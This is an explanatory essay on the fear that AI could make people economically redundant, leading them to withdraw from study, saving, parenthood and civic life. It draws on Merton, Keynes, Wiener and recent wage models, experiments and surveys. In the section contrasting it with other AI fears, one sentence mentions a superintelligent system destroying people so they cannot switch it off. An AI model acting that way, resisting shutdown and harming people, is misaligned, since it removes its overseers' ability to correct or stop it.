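# The risk that people come to believe the economy no longer needs them and stop building a future

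## The scenario and where the idea comes from

A person is economically redundant when they cannot earn enough from their work to cover the cost of supporting them. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) could put most people in this position, as machines come to do most work more cheaply. The scenario starts from that possibility and ends in a slow decline of civilisation, without a war or an attack by machines. People conclude that they cost more than they are worth, and they stop studying, saving, having children and taking part in public life. Their society then loses a future it could have had, partly because people expected to lose it.

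The scenario is a chain of four links:

- Economic redundancy: people can no longer earn their upkeep, which is the cost of keeping a person alive at an acceptable standard.
- Perceived redundancy: people believe, rightly or wrongly, that this is true of those like themselves, or soon will be.
- Withdrawal: people who believe it cease to invest in the future, for example by giving up study, saving, parenthood or civic life.
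- Confirmation: the withdrawal produces conditions that seem to prove the belief right.

Any of these can occur without the next, and the belief can occur without the redundancy. A student may drop an accountancy course because of a forecast about AI while accountants still earn good money. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that people who continue to work may still feel socially useless. Someone else may know that no employer wants them and still raise children and run the local choir. So neither proof that AI is displacing workers nor evidence of healthy wages would settle whether the scenario is happening.

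### A run on a sound bank

Confirmation is the least familiar of the four, and the standard account of it comes from sociology. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) explains it with a story about an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is healthy, and a large share of its assets is liquid. One Wednesday its president notices factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although they are not usually paid until Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. No bank can repay all its depositors at once, so each depositor has a reason to withdraw before the others, and each person who joins the queue makes the rumour more credible to those watching. After a second day of withdrawals the bank fails, which makes the originally false rumour true.

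Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which makes the view come true. If a false rumour that a bank is insolvent sets off a run that closes it, whoever spread the rumour can point to the closure as proof of having been right. Merton called this a "reign of error".

People now use "self-fulfilling prophecy" loosely for almost any belief that has consequences. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) limits the term to cases where a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and where at least some of those involved think their belief reflected the facts when it actually produced them. He excludes driving on the left in Britain, because drivers know they do it only because they expect one another to. He also relaxes the requirement that the belief start out false, since sometimes there is no fact yet for it to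 contradict. This matters for a sixteen-year-old who wonders whether anyone will pay for their work when they are forty, because the answer isn't settled yet and depends partly on what they do next.

Merton's main application was to racial discrimination in the United States, where the people who held the belief were not the ones who suffered for it. White officials who thought Black children less able spent less on their schools, then cited the small number of Black graduates as evidence. Mississippi spent a fifth as much on the average Black pupil as on the average white pupil. Biggs suspects that the belief did little to cause the lower spending. If it was mainly an excuse for hatred and fear, changing white people's minds about Black children's intelligence would not have changed school budgets.

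The same doubt applies to the redundancy scenario. If young couples stay childless because they cannot afford a home, then their talk of being unneeded describes their situation but did not cause it, so it is not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Merton also mentions the opposite case in a footnote, the "suicidal prophecy", which is a prediction that fails because it changes people's behaviour. A forecast of mass redundancy might fail this way if it drove people to retrain, or to demand a different distribution of income in time. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the people who hear the forecast think they can do anything about it.

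### Two loops

Talk of a self-fulfilling decline tends to run together two processes that rest on different beliefs.

In what one might call the redundancy loop, believing that one will become redundant helps to cause the redundancy. Someone who expects machines to undercut them at everything stops training. Their skills fall behind, employers offer less for their work, and they can no longer earn enough to live on, though they could have if they had kept training. Merton gives the smaller example of an anxious student who is convinced of failing an exam, spends more time worrying than studying, and then does badly. The loop requires that training still makes a difference. If machines will undercut a person at every task whatever that person learns, the forecast is correct regardless of what the person believes.

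In the lost-future loop, people may be right that the economy no longer needs their work. Suppose machines produce nearly everything, human work earns almost nothing, and there is enough wealth to keep everyone comfortable. People could still raise children, learn things for their own sake and govern themselves, so the true belief that nobody will pay for their work need not do any harm. The harm comes when they infer that people the economy doesn't need have no future worth preparing for. If enough of them act on that inference, schools empty, associations close, and fewer people remain to demand a share of what the machines make. When their future turns out badly as a result, they blame the machines.

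Evidence about one loop may be useless for the other. The redundancy loop depends on whether training still pays, which researchers can check using figures on wages and the returns to education. Those figures cannot show whether people are able to live without an economic role and still think the future worth the trouble. Assuring people that their work still sells would not help either if it no longer did. The loops also differ in how many people they need. The redundancy loop can operate in a single person, just as one student can fulfil a prophecy about an exam. The lost-future loop is closer to the bank run, in which many people act and each is partly reacting to the others, because public life does not end when one person drops out of it.

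Neither loop would be easy to recognise while it was running. We know Merton's bank was sound only because he invented the example and made it so. A town that gave up may look much the same after thirty years as a town that never had a chance. Biggs makes the general point that self-fulfilling prophecies are very hard to distinguish from cases where belief merely followed the facts.

### Future orientation and how psychologists measure it

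Withdrawal erodes future orientation, here meaning the degree to which people imagine, value and act for their own and their society's future. *Exploring Adolescents’ Future Time Orientation* distinguishes a general trait, the capacity to anticipate and structure the future, from a person's thoughts and feelings about the future in one area of life, such as a career. The distinction matters because a person could lose all interest in a career and still plan carefully for a family.

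Most measures are questionnaires. In the Zimbardo Time Perspective Inventory, people rate how well each of 56 statements describes them, from 1 to 5. One of its five subscales covers the future, and another covers a fatalistic attitude to the present, which is perhaps closer to what the scenario describes. Participants in *Willing to wait*, a study of anorexia symptoms, filled in this inventory and also listed ten things they had thought about in the previous two weeks. They marked each thought as mainly about the past, the present or the future, and their score was the share of future thoughts. The Consideration of Future Consequences scale, one of several used in *Gratitude and health behaviours*, includes a statement about being willing to give up happiness now for later results.

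Psychologists can also watch what people choose. In a delay discounting task, such as the one in *Regret Expression and Social Learning Increases Delay to Sexual Gratification*, participants choose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one day to five years. The experimenter varies the smaller sum until the participant finds the two options equally attractive. Someone who would accept $400 today instead of $1,000 next year values the future less than someone who would accept no less than $900.

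Most of these items concern the respondent's own daily life, money or happiness. They barely measure whether people still act for their society's future. Birth rates or voting may be better, though cruder, indicators of that. A higher score is also not always healthier, since *Willing to wait* found that anorexia symptoms were associated with more future orientation.

### How it differs from other fears about AI

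In the best-known stories of AI catastrophe, a system more intelligent than people destroys them, either so that they cannot switch it off or in pursuit of some other goal. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, associates this prospect with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and contrasts it with one in which people survive but have no use. Machines that did exactly what their owners wanted would be enough to bring about the redundancy scenario. This scenario is narrower than gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as these stop depending on people. That loss could speed up if people stopped building a future.

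Another fear is that if obedient machines grant every wish, people will hand over one effort after another until they have lost their abilities and have nothing left to strive for. One might call this comfortable obsolescence. The outcome can look like withdrawal, but it comes from satisfaction. In the redundancy scenario, people give up because of how they judge their own worth, and they may be quite miserable when they do. If comfort is the cause, the people with the most done for them should withdraw first, rather than those who think themselves unneeded, rich or poor, as we would expect if the belief is the cause.

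### Where the idea comes from

No single text appears to set out the whole chain. It is better understood as the point where several older lines of thought meet.

The claim that machines will make people redundant is at least as old as the computer. In *Cybernetics*, his 1948 book on control and communication in animals and machines, Wiener observed that a labourer with a pick and shovel cannot live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected computing machines to do the same to routine brainwork, leaving the average person with "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". A similar line in his *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised) applies only to people who have nothing but physical strength to offer. But in that book he also predicted unemployment that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", and expected the new machines to take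 ten to twenty years to become established.

That unemployment did not arrive when predicted. Harari concedes that such fears have so far proved wrong because there was always something people did better than machines, but he says this is not a law of nature. He expects a class of "unemployable" people to emerge and thinks technology will probably make it feasible to feed them anyway. The lost-future loop starts from this situation. Harari also says that most of what children learn at school will probably be irrelevant by the time they are forty. He concludes that people will have to keep learning all their lives, though he doubts that many can. A teenager might instead conclude that school is pointless and stop attending.

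Wiener wanted his forecast to do some good, so he took it to one or two senior figures in the American trade unions. They listened sympathetically but could take it no further. They shared his impression that union leaders knew wages and shop-floor disputes well but were unprepared for much larger questions. His answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling.

Keynes (1930) had already worried about what people would do in such a society. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that within a century living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and the struggle for subsistence more or less over. Mankind would then be "deprived of its traditional purpose", and he feared a general "nervous breakdown". He had little evidence for this beyond the unhappiness of well-off wives with no household work to do and the poor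 record of the idle rich, whom he saw as an early example of how everyone else would live. He suggested a fifteen-hour week as a stopgap, and expected the change to come "gradually, not as a catastrophe".

Keynes is an awkward source for this worry, though, because he looked forward to people caring less about the future. He mocked the "purposive" man, who cares about the remote results of his actions and never about the actions themselves, and who loves only his cat's kittens, or really the kittens' kittens. He hoped that people in an age of plenty would honour those who can enjoy the day. If he was right, some of what looks like withdrawal would be recovery from a bad habit. But he thought it would remain reasonable to pursue economic ends for others after it had ceased to be reasonable for oneself. On that view, saving less for one's own old age may be sensible in a rich society, but neglecting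 the next generation would not be.

Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist, took nearly the opposite view. In *The Image of the Future*, written in the 1950s, he argued that a society's images of its future pull it forward, and that once such an image decays "the culture does not long survive" (quoted in Bergquist's *The Nature of True Freedom III*). His translator, Boulding, describes a mechanism in *Why Imagine The Future?*: images of what does not yet exist inspire intentions, and people then move towards what they imagine through their daily choices.

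*A Feeling for the Future* (Kelker, 1996) explains that Polak also separated two kinds of pessimism. Essence pessimists think existence itself is bad, while influence pessimists think people can do little to change it. Someone who expects machines to make the world rich but sees no part in it for people is an optimist about essence and a pessimist about influence. The lost-future loop requires this state of mind.

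Polak's thesis is hard to test against history. He writes that the rise and fall of images of the future "precedes or accompanies" that of cultures, but an image that only accompanies a decline may be a symptom rather than a cause. He also thought the West of the 1950s had alarmingly few hopeful images, yet western Europe had rapid economic growth and a baby boom in the years that followed.

A 2025 essay by the economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the head of the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to describing what it is like to hold the belief, which none of the writers above does. In extracts published in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?*, Balwit recalls being proud that she could write 2,000 words an hour. She calls that skill obsolete now that her company's model, Claude, is so much faster, and says that using it humbles her in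 what once made her feel "uniquely valuable". Cowen, who has tenure and does not fear for his job, asks himself every day how he will stay relevant.

People in other satisfying jobs may come to share their unease. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that, by 2013 estimates, the jobs most open to automation were those people found least satisfying and meaningful. By 2023 estimates, which account for generative AI, the pattern weakens or even reverses, and the exposed occupations include teaching and therapy. But people in exposed occupations may keep their jobs, and they may feel uneasy without giving up on building a future. When Balwit wrote, she still judged her own prose better than the model's, and both she and Cowen had responded to the threat by working on it.

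## When a person costs more than their work can earn

Whether someone is economically redundant depends on what an hour of their work sells for and what it costs to support them. Cheap machines can greatly lower the price of their work while the cost of supporting them hardly changes.

### The machine's price and the person's upkeep

Suppose a machine does in one minute, equally well, what a person does in an hour. If machine time costs $6 an hour, that minute costs $0.10, so the person's hour is worth at most $0.10 to anyone who could rent the machine instead. An employer may pay more for a while, out of loyalty or because switching is a nuisance. But competitors who use the machine can charge less, and eventually the employer has to cut the wage, switch to the machine or close.

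Now suppose machines are scarce and an hour of machine time costs $600. The same minute then costs $10, so the person's hour is worth up to $10, even though the machine and the person are each as good at the job as before.

In *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) sets out a limit on wages for work that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can do just as well as people. The hourly wage can be no higher than λ × k × r, where r is the price of renting computing hardware for an hour, k is the hardware time an agent needs for one unit of work, and λ is the number of units that equal one hour of a person's work. If hardware rents for $2 an hour and a person is as productive as the agent, the ceiling is $2 an hour for a task that needs a frontier model and $0.10 for one that a small model can do. These figures are illustrations based on 2024–2025 prices,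 and the ceiling ranges from $0.05 to $10 across all of Zhu's cases. A shortage of workers normally raises pay, but it cannot push pay past the ceiling because employers would rent more hardware.

The person's living costs do not fall with their pay. If food, housing, heating and medicine cost $60 a day, someone who works eight hours a day needs to earn $7.50 an hour. At $10 an hour they earn $80 a day, which covers their costs, but at $0.10 an hour they earn 80 cents. In this example, a person becomes redundant once machine time costs less than $450 an hour, however hard they work.

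Machines have running costs too, but those may be far below a person's. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can replace people in every kind of work, Matthew Barnett explains that wages cannot stay below subsistence when all workers are human, because workers would starve and the resulting shortage would raise pay again. If machines can fill every gap, no shortage develops, and the only lower limit on pay is the cost of the energy the machines need.

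Machines might also make food and housing so cheap that a tiny wage would cover them. That depends on whether wages fall faster than the price of what people need. The economist Anton Korinek, in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, and points out that food takes a lot of energy to produce.

### Horses and oats

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with farm horses. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses lost theirs in farming until tractors had replaced them all. His newsletter article from the same year, quoted in *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), explains why horses could not keep their place by working for less. A farmer could not put off buying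 a tractor by feeding the horses fewer oats. A horse's upkeep is its wage, and a horse fed too little cannot work at all.

Leontief himself saw one flaw in comparing people to horses. Getting rid of horses caused no political trouble, he wrote, "since horses don't vote". People can elect a government that taxes the owners of machines and supports everyone else.

People can also earn income from machines they own. Leontief's example was a prosperous Iowa farm. Fifty years earlier, the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, and nearly all their income was in effect wages. By the 1980s they worked far less, and their labour at the going rate might have earned them even less than before, but the return on their machinery more than made up for it. *Automation and Job Loss* objects that this example leaves out other farming families. Over the same half-century, the share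 of American workers in farming fell from 25–30% to 2–3%, so most farming families did not end up owning a mechanised farm.

People, unlike horses, are also customers, but this seems the weakest of the three differences. Someone who loses their wage can keep buying things only if money reaches them some other way, and Korinek argues that an economy could run without human demand, with machines producing for other machines.

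None of these differences raises the price of an hour of a person's work. Votes and property can secure someone's upkeep, but if that hour still sells for $0.10, the person is economically redundant, though perhaps quite comfortable. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect roughly this outcome. They think full automation will make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. Their company, Mechanize, is in the business of automating work, so they have an interest in predicting that most people will benefit. The people who own nothing to begin with would benefit least.

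People can also change trades, whereas horses were good for little besides pulling and carrying. This difference does matter for wages, and it may be why Leontief's warning has not come true so far. American unemployment was above 10% when he gave it, and it was 5.5% or lower in several later periods.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often respond to the claim that machines will be better at everything by citing comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer who is worse at everything gains by doing what it is least bad at. The best-known argument of this kind about AI is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), in which the economics blogger Noah Smith grants that AI may become better than people at every task but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs.

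In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor has nothing else useful to do, the total is $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, the total is $2,200. So the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing the same work.

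The example depends on computing power being scarce. If there were enough for all the worthwhile engineering and all the patients, using some on a patient would take none away from engineering. Smith's answer is that there will never be enough, because a society with more AI is richer, wants more, and keeps finding valuable things for AI to do. That is a good reason to think computing power will always have a price, but a weaker reason to think the price will be high. In the example of the one-minute machine, the person's useful work is to save somebody a minute of machine time. That minute is worth $10 when machines are scarce and $0.10 when they are plentiful. Comparative advantage holds at both prices, but the person can live on the wage only at the higher one.

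Barnett's essay for Epoch AI makes the same objection, that a job always exists for someone willing to work for almost nothing, and that comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy food. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that AI would also do the kinds of work people specialise in, contrary to the common belief that people would have some work to themselves. An economy full of AI would be like the very large country in a textbook model of trade, with people as the small one. The small country may specialise in one good, but the large country makes both and so sets their relative prices.

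Smith's argument is more cautious than his title suggests. He says that good jobs are possible, but that they depend on some limit that constrains AI and not people. The cost of building chip factories may be such a limit, since it has doubled about every four years. Energy is not, because people need it too. If owners of AI can turn more energy into more computing power, they may bid up the price of energy until other people cannot afford fuel or food. He thinks something like this happened to horses. Their feed became cheaper, but they also took up city land and human attention that people could use more profitably for other things. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added that one could read it as an argument for limiting data centres.

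### How far wages could fall

So Smith and Barnett disagree less about comparative advantage than about what will stay scarce. Formal models help show how much depends on this.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the least demanding tasks first. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one makes the others more valuable, as faster ovens make a baker's kneading more valuable. Early automation therefore raises wages. Later, so few tasks remain for people that labour stops being scarce, and wages fall to what a machine earns. In a simulation from Korinek's lecture, wages start to fall when machines do about 80% of tasks. Because wages in this model rise before they collapse, rising wages are poor evidence against a later collapse.

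Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left for people to do. But if there is a hardest task that people do, machines eventually become able to do it, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. In one simulation, wages collapse and then recover because a burst of automation outpaces investment, which later catches up.

A collapse in this sense need not take wages below upkeep. Restrepo also concludes that wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person's work, and that labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. Yet he finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them would increase total output,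 which is impossible in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently. So on average they must earn at least as much outside. This result applies to workers as a group, so someone whose last protected task has just been automated could still take a large pay cut.

The argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the machines for it. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett thinks it will determine what happens in the long run.

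Barnett uses a standard formula for output, Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where L is labour (human and artificial), K is capital, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. Suppose labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed. If land's exponent is 0.1, wages fall by half unless technology doubles. If it is 0.3, they fall by almost nine-tenths. The long-run danger therefore depends heavily on land's exponent, which nobody can measure for a future economy.

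Barnett accepts that technology may improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years. He doubts that it can do so forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. Overall, he guesses a one in three chance that wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents the main near-term model, with three scenarios up to 2030 and no estimate of how likely each is. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in all other jobs than they would have been without AI. Many office workers would have a miserable few years, but this is far from a situation in which people in general can't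 earn their upkeep. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

### Whether buyers will pay extra for a person

Everything so far assumes that buyers do not care who did the work. If they do care, a machine is not a full substitute and its price does not cap the wage. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priests and judges. They show that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports that the economist Alex Imas also believes the relational side of work will become scarce and therefore more valuable. Restrepo is less sure that people would still prefer a human if the alternative were good enough. He asks whether anyone would deny sick children far better medical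 care because a machine provided it.

Buyers can only pay extra for human work if they know which work is human. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that this should be verified because cheap machine output otherwise becomes the benchmark for judging whether human work is worth its price.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, October 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether such labels help. The experiment created a market in simple computer games with 1,025 American participants. Producers started with a plain black-and-white game, similar to Tetris or Pong, and had three rounds of messages to tell an AI coding agent how to improve it. In the rival version, another AI model wrote the same coding agent a single message without testing the game. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1,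 to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. Producers received that amount as a bonus.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for a game the AI had designed alone and $0.37 for one a person had designed. The AI also did better than a second group of 180 producers who worked in creative industries, 51 of them in video games, but by a smaller margin. A separate set of buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative than those of either group. There was no sign of a top tier of human designers whose best games beat the AI's best.

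Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game and left others to guess. Buyers who did not know offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones. Those who did know offered 6.0 cents more, and the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. The buyers left to guess could not tell the two kinds of game apart, giving the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-designed and the human games 58%.

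Before the producers saw the AI's idea, they expected its game to sell for less than their own. The amateurs predicted a gap of 9 cents and the professionals predicted 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the idea, before playing the game. So in this market people underestimated how replaceable they were, which is the opposite of the mistake that starts the redundancy loop. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this mistake can also do harm, since people who do not see replacement coming have little reason to retrain.

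The result is evidence against the hope that a "human-made" label will protect creative workers, but only in a narrow case. The coding agent built every game, including the human ones, so the label meant only that a person had given the instructions. Someone who pays extra for a hand-thrown pot may well not pay extra for that. The buyers also didn't know the producers and were spending small sums on about a minute of play. The experiment did not test nursing, teaching or live music, where the person's presence may be much of what the customer pays for. Conlon and Schwardmann also doubt how far the result extends to markets with stars, such as books and music.

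### What the employment figures show so far

The best current data do not show employment or pay falling across many occupations, as they should be if machines were already undercutting most people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI it rose by about 4%.

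The exception is young people. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and basic pay has not adjusted in the same way. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it mainly as an aid.

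AI is a plausible cause, but the data do not establish it. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education levels in different occupations, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms.

Evidence from France is similarly mixed. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years (Genre and Parpais). INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, finds that in both France and the United States, employment in computer programming is falling while the value the sector produces is rising. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, concludes that studies cannot yet determine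 AI's total effect on jobs, and adds that employers sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

In Canada, employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations both more and less exposed to AI. Growth was generally weaker for younger and less educated employees. One would not expect generative AI to hit less educated employees first, so something other than AI is probably holding back at least part of the Canadian job market.

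Job counts are an imperfect test of demand for labour. Korinek argues that after the first shock most people still need work and will take what they can get, so a lasting fall in demand shows up mainly as lower pay. For now, a graduate in an exposed field has some reason to worry about getting a first job, but most workers have no reason, from these figures, to conclude that they can't earn their upkeep.

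### Price and worth

In the example of the one-minute machine, an hour of the same person's work sold for $0.10 or $10, depending only on the machine's rental price. A wage is limited by the cost of replacing the work, which can be very different from how much good the work does. If software that teaches reading becomes almost free, a reading teacher's pay may fall to almost nothing, even though children still learn to read from that teacher.

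The price also leaves out what the work means to the person doing it. More than 80% of the producers in the games experiment were at least moderately proud of what they had made, and 92% would have paid something to do the task rather than skip it. Conlon and Schwardmann note that if AI took over the work, national income figures would count the better games but not this loss.

Restrepo ends by writing that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". This follows from his model as a claim about output. But someone who goes from "I cost more than I can earn" to "I cost more than I am worth" is also assuming that a person is worth what their work sells for. That assumption is in none of these models, and it would mean that a newborn baby is worth nothing.

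## How people come to believe they are not needed

Few people will ever read an economic model of their own wages. They are more likely to watch a machine do part of their job, or to hear a technology executive say that the job will soon disappear, and to draw a conclusion from that. They could draw any of three, which surveys and news stories tend to mix up:

- Fewer jobs: AI will leave less paid work to go round.
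- No job for me: people like me won't be able to earn a living.
- No use for people: people like me will have nothing to contribute, paid or unpaid.

The belief that there is "no job for me" is perceived redundancy. The belief that there is "no use for people" goes further, and is closer to the one behind the lost-future loop. Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A plumber may expect AI to destroy millions of office jobs and still feel quite safe. A retired woman who will never earn again may know how much her grandchildren need her. Someone can even expect to have a job but be of no use in it. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate), one young mathematician worried less about getting a permanent university post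 than about what value they would bring to it five or ten years later.

### Comparison with a machine

People form this belief most directly when they see a machine do their own task better. Some experimental evidence suggests that this changes minds quickly. The game producers described earlier stopped expecting to beat the AI as soon as they read its idea. But they changed their minds about one game, which is a much narrower conclusion than believing that the economy has no place for them.

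In an experiment reported in *The New Social Image* (2026), fifty participants watched videos and imagined working alongside an AI that was either competent or not, and that either took the initiative or waited. Their average rating of their own effectiveness ranged from 3.87 to 5.79 across the four scenarios. Their confidence in their own ability therefore varied with the AI they imagined, though imagining an AI colleague is a weak substitute for working with one. *The Comparative Trap* (2026), a questionnaire study of how comparing oneself with other people feeds unhealthy AI use, leaves comparison with the AI itself to future research.

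Many people can watch AI work every day without much distress, which suggests that comparing themselves with it is not enough to produce despair. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, found that AI made 18% of daily users angry, compared with 59% of those who never used it. Angry people may avoid AI, so this doesn't show that using it makes people less angry.

One reason may be that a person outdone by AI at one task can move to another. A respondent in the mathematics survey spent two weeks on a proof of a lemma, a minor result needed for a larger one. The proof turned out to be wrong, and an AI immediately found a much shorter one that worked. The respondent was upset, gave up that kind of proof and turned to more conceptual work. Another respondent was getting more done than ever with AI, but had become much more pessimistic because they expected it to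 overtake them at their remaining tasks within a year.

### Losing a skill that gave a person standing

Some skills are also part of a person's identity, both to themselves and to others. Misha, a 24-year-old computing graduate interviewed in The Irish Times' *More harmful than helpful*, said that advances in AI had made his coding skills less valuable and that junior developers now seemed to be "micromanaging AI". Bigganchinta's Bengali article *বিশ্বজুড়ে গণিতবিদেরা কেন কাঁদছেন* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wept so loudly over OpenAI's results that he woke his daughter. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University also broke down. He felt that mathematicians had been able to think of themselves as people who discover things and give them to the world, and that this identity was changing.

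Neither man is likely to lose his job, so they are mourning something other than a wage. Younger people have a more practical problem, because they also need hard-won skills to show strangers their ability. One respondent to the mathematics survey pointed out that tenured professors had proved themselves before AI, and wondered how a hiring committee would know that a newcomer was clever if an AI could reproduce the newcomer's papers. Another felt insulted when professors handed over AI-generated proofs to check, because this reduced a collaborator to a "machine checker".

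These are individual accounts rather than experiments. They show that some people feel this way, but not how often losing a skill leads to the feeling, or how often the feeling becomes a belief about people in general.

### Forecasts by company leaders

Most people cannot test the best AI systems on their own work, let alone next year's, so they rely partly on the people who build them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from hundreds of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 120 conclusions about employment, 66 were optimistic and 36 were pessimistic.

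An optimist in this paper may still expect AI to eliminate jobs. The paper examines in detail a disagreement between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect this. They differ over whether the gains will go to a few people, whether the job market will right itself without government action, and how much disruption is acceptable on the way to something better. More generally, when an optimistic conclusion about jobs was paired with a pessimistic one, the two contradicted each other only 37% of the time, compared with 82% for existential risk. A casual listener could hear both sides and become more convinced that there will be fewer jobs.

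Koçak and colleagues studied what the speakers argued, so their results don't show what listeners came to believe. Beeban Kidron, a child safety campaigner in the House of Lords, thinks the effect is severe. She told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that young people "feel rubbed out" because adults urge them to embrace the technology while telling them there are no jobs. Students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, when he spoke of AI touching every profession, but the booing doesn't show whether they believed him.

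How leaders phrase a forecast could matter as much as its content. One respondent to the mathematics survey objected that people discuss AI as a wave of progress "happening to us" when it consists of decisions, mostly by companies. Describing AI as a wave is much nearer to Polak's influence pessimism than describing it as decisions, because it suggests that people can only get out of the way and cannot oppose it.

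### Guessing what everyone else believes

People may also act on the belief because others hold it, even if they don't hold it themselves. In Merton's story, a depositor who knew that the bank was sound would still have had good reason to join the queue. Some young mathematicians are in a similar position. One feared that grants would shrink as institutions began to see human mathematicians as irrelevant. Another would have preferred never to use AI in mathematics but felt forced to keep up with colleagues who did, and said they would strictly obey a shared rule limiting its use. A third had not changed plans but saw other young researchers losing the will to stay.

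Remarks like these don't show how much weight people give to other people's opinions. Researchers could measure this by telling some participants what their peers expect, telling others nothing, and comparing what the two groups then expect for themselves. They would need to ask about all three beliefs, because learning that friends expect fewer jobs might do little to make someone feel useless.

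### What the surveys asked

The clearest evidence that people expect AI to reduce jobs comes from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), which reports a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. The survey asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30, 73% said fewer, up from 61% in 2024. Among all adults, the figure rose from 64% to 71%. Young adults had caught up with those aged 30 to 64 and were not unusually pessimistic.

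Pew also asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited, more concerned, or equally both. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026. Pew changed the question's wording after 2021, when it had described AI as programs that learn tasks humans typically do (Pew Research Center, 2026). That description might have raised concern, so the change probably doesn't explain the increase. But people can worry about AI in daily life because of fake pictures or chatbots without thinking about work.

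Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 online between 24 February and 4 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. It asked how far they agreed with statements beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me". Over the previous year, the share who agreed that it made them angry rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who felt anxious hardly changed, at 42%. Excitement fell by 14 points to 22%, and hopefulness by nine points to 18%.

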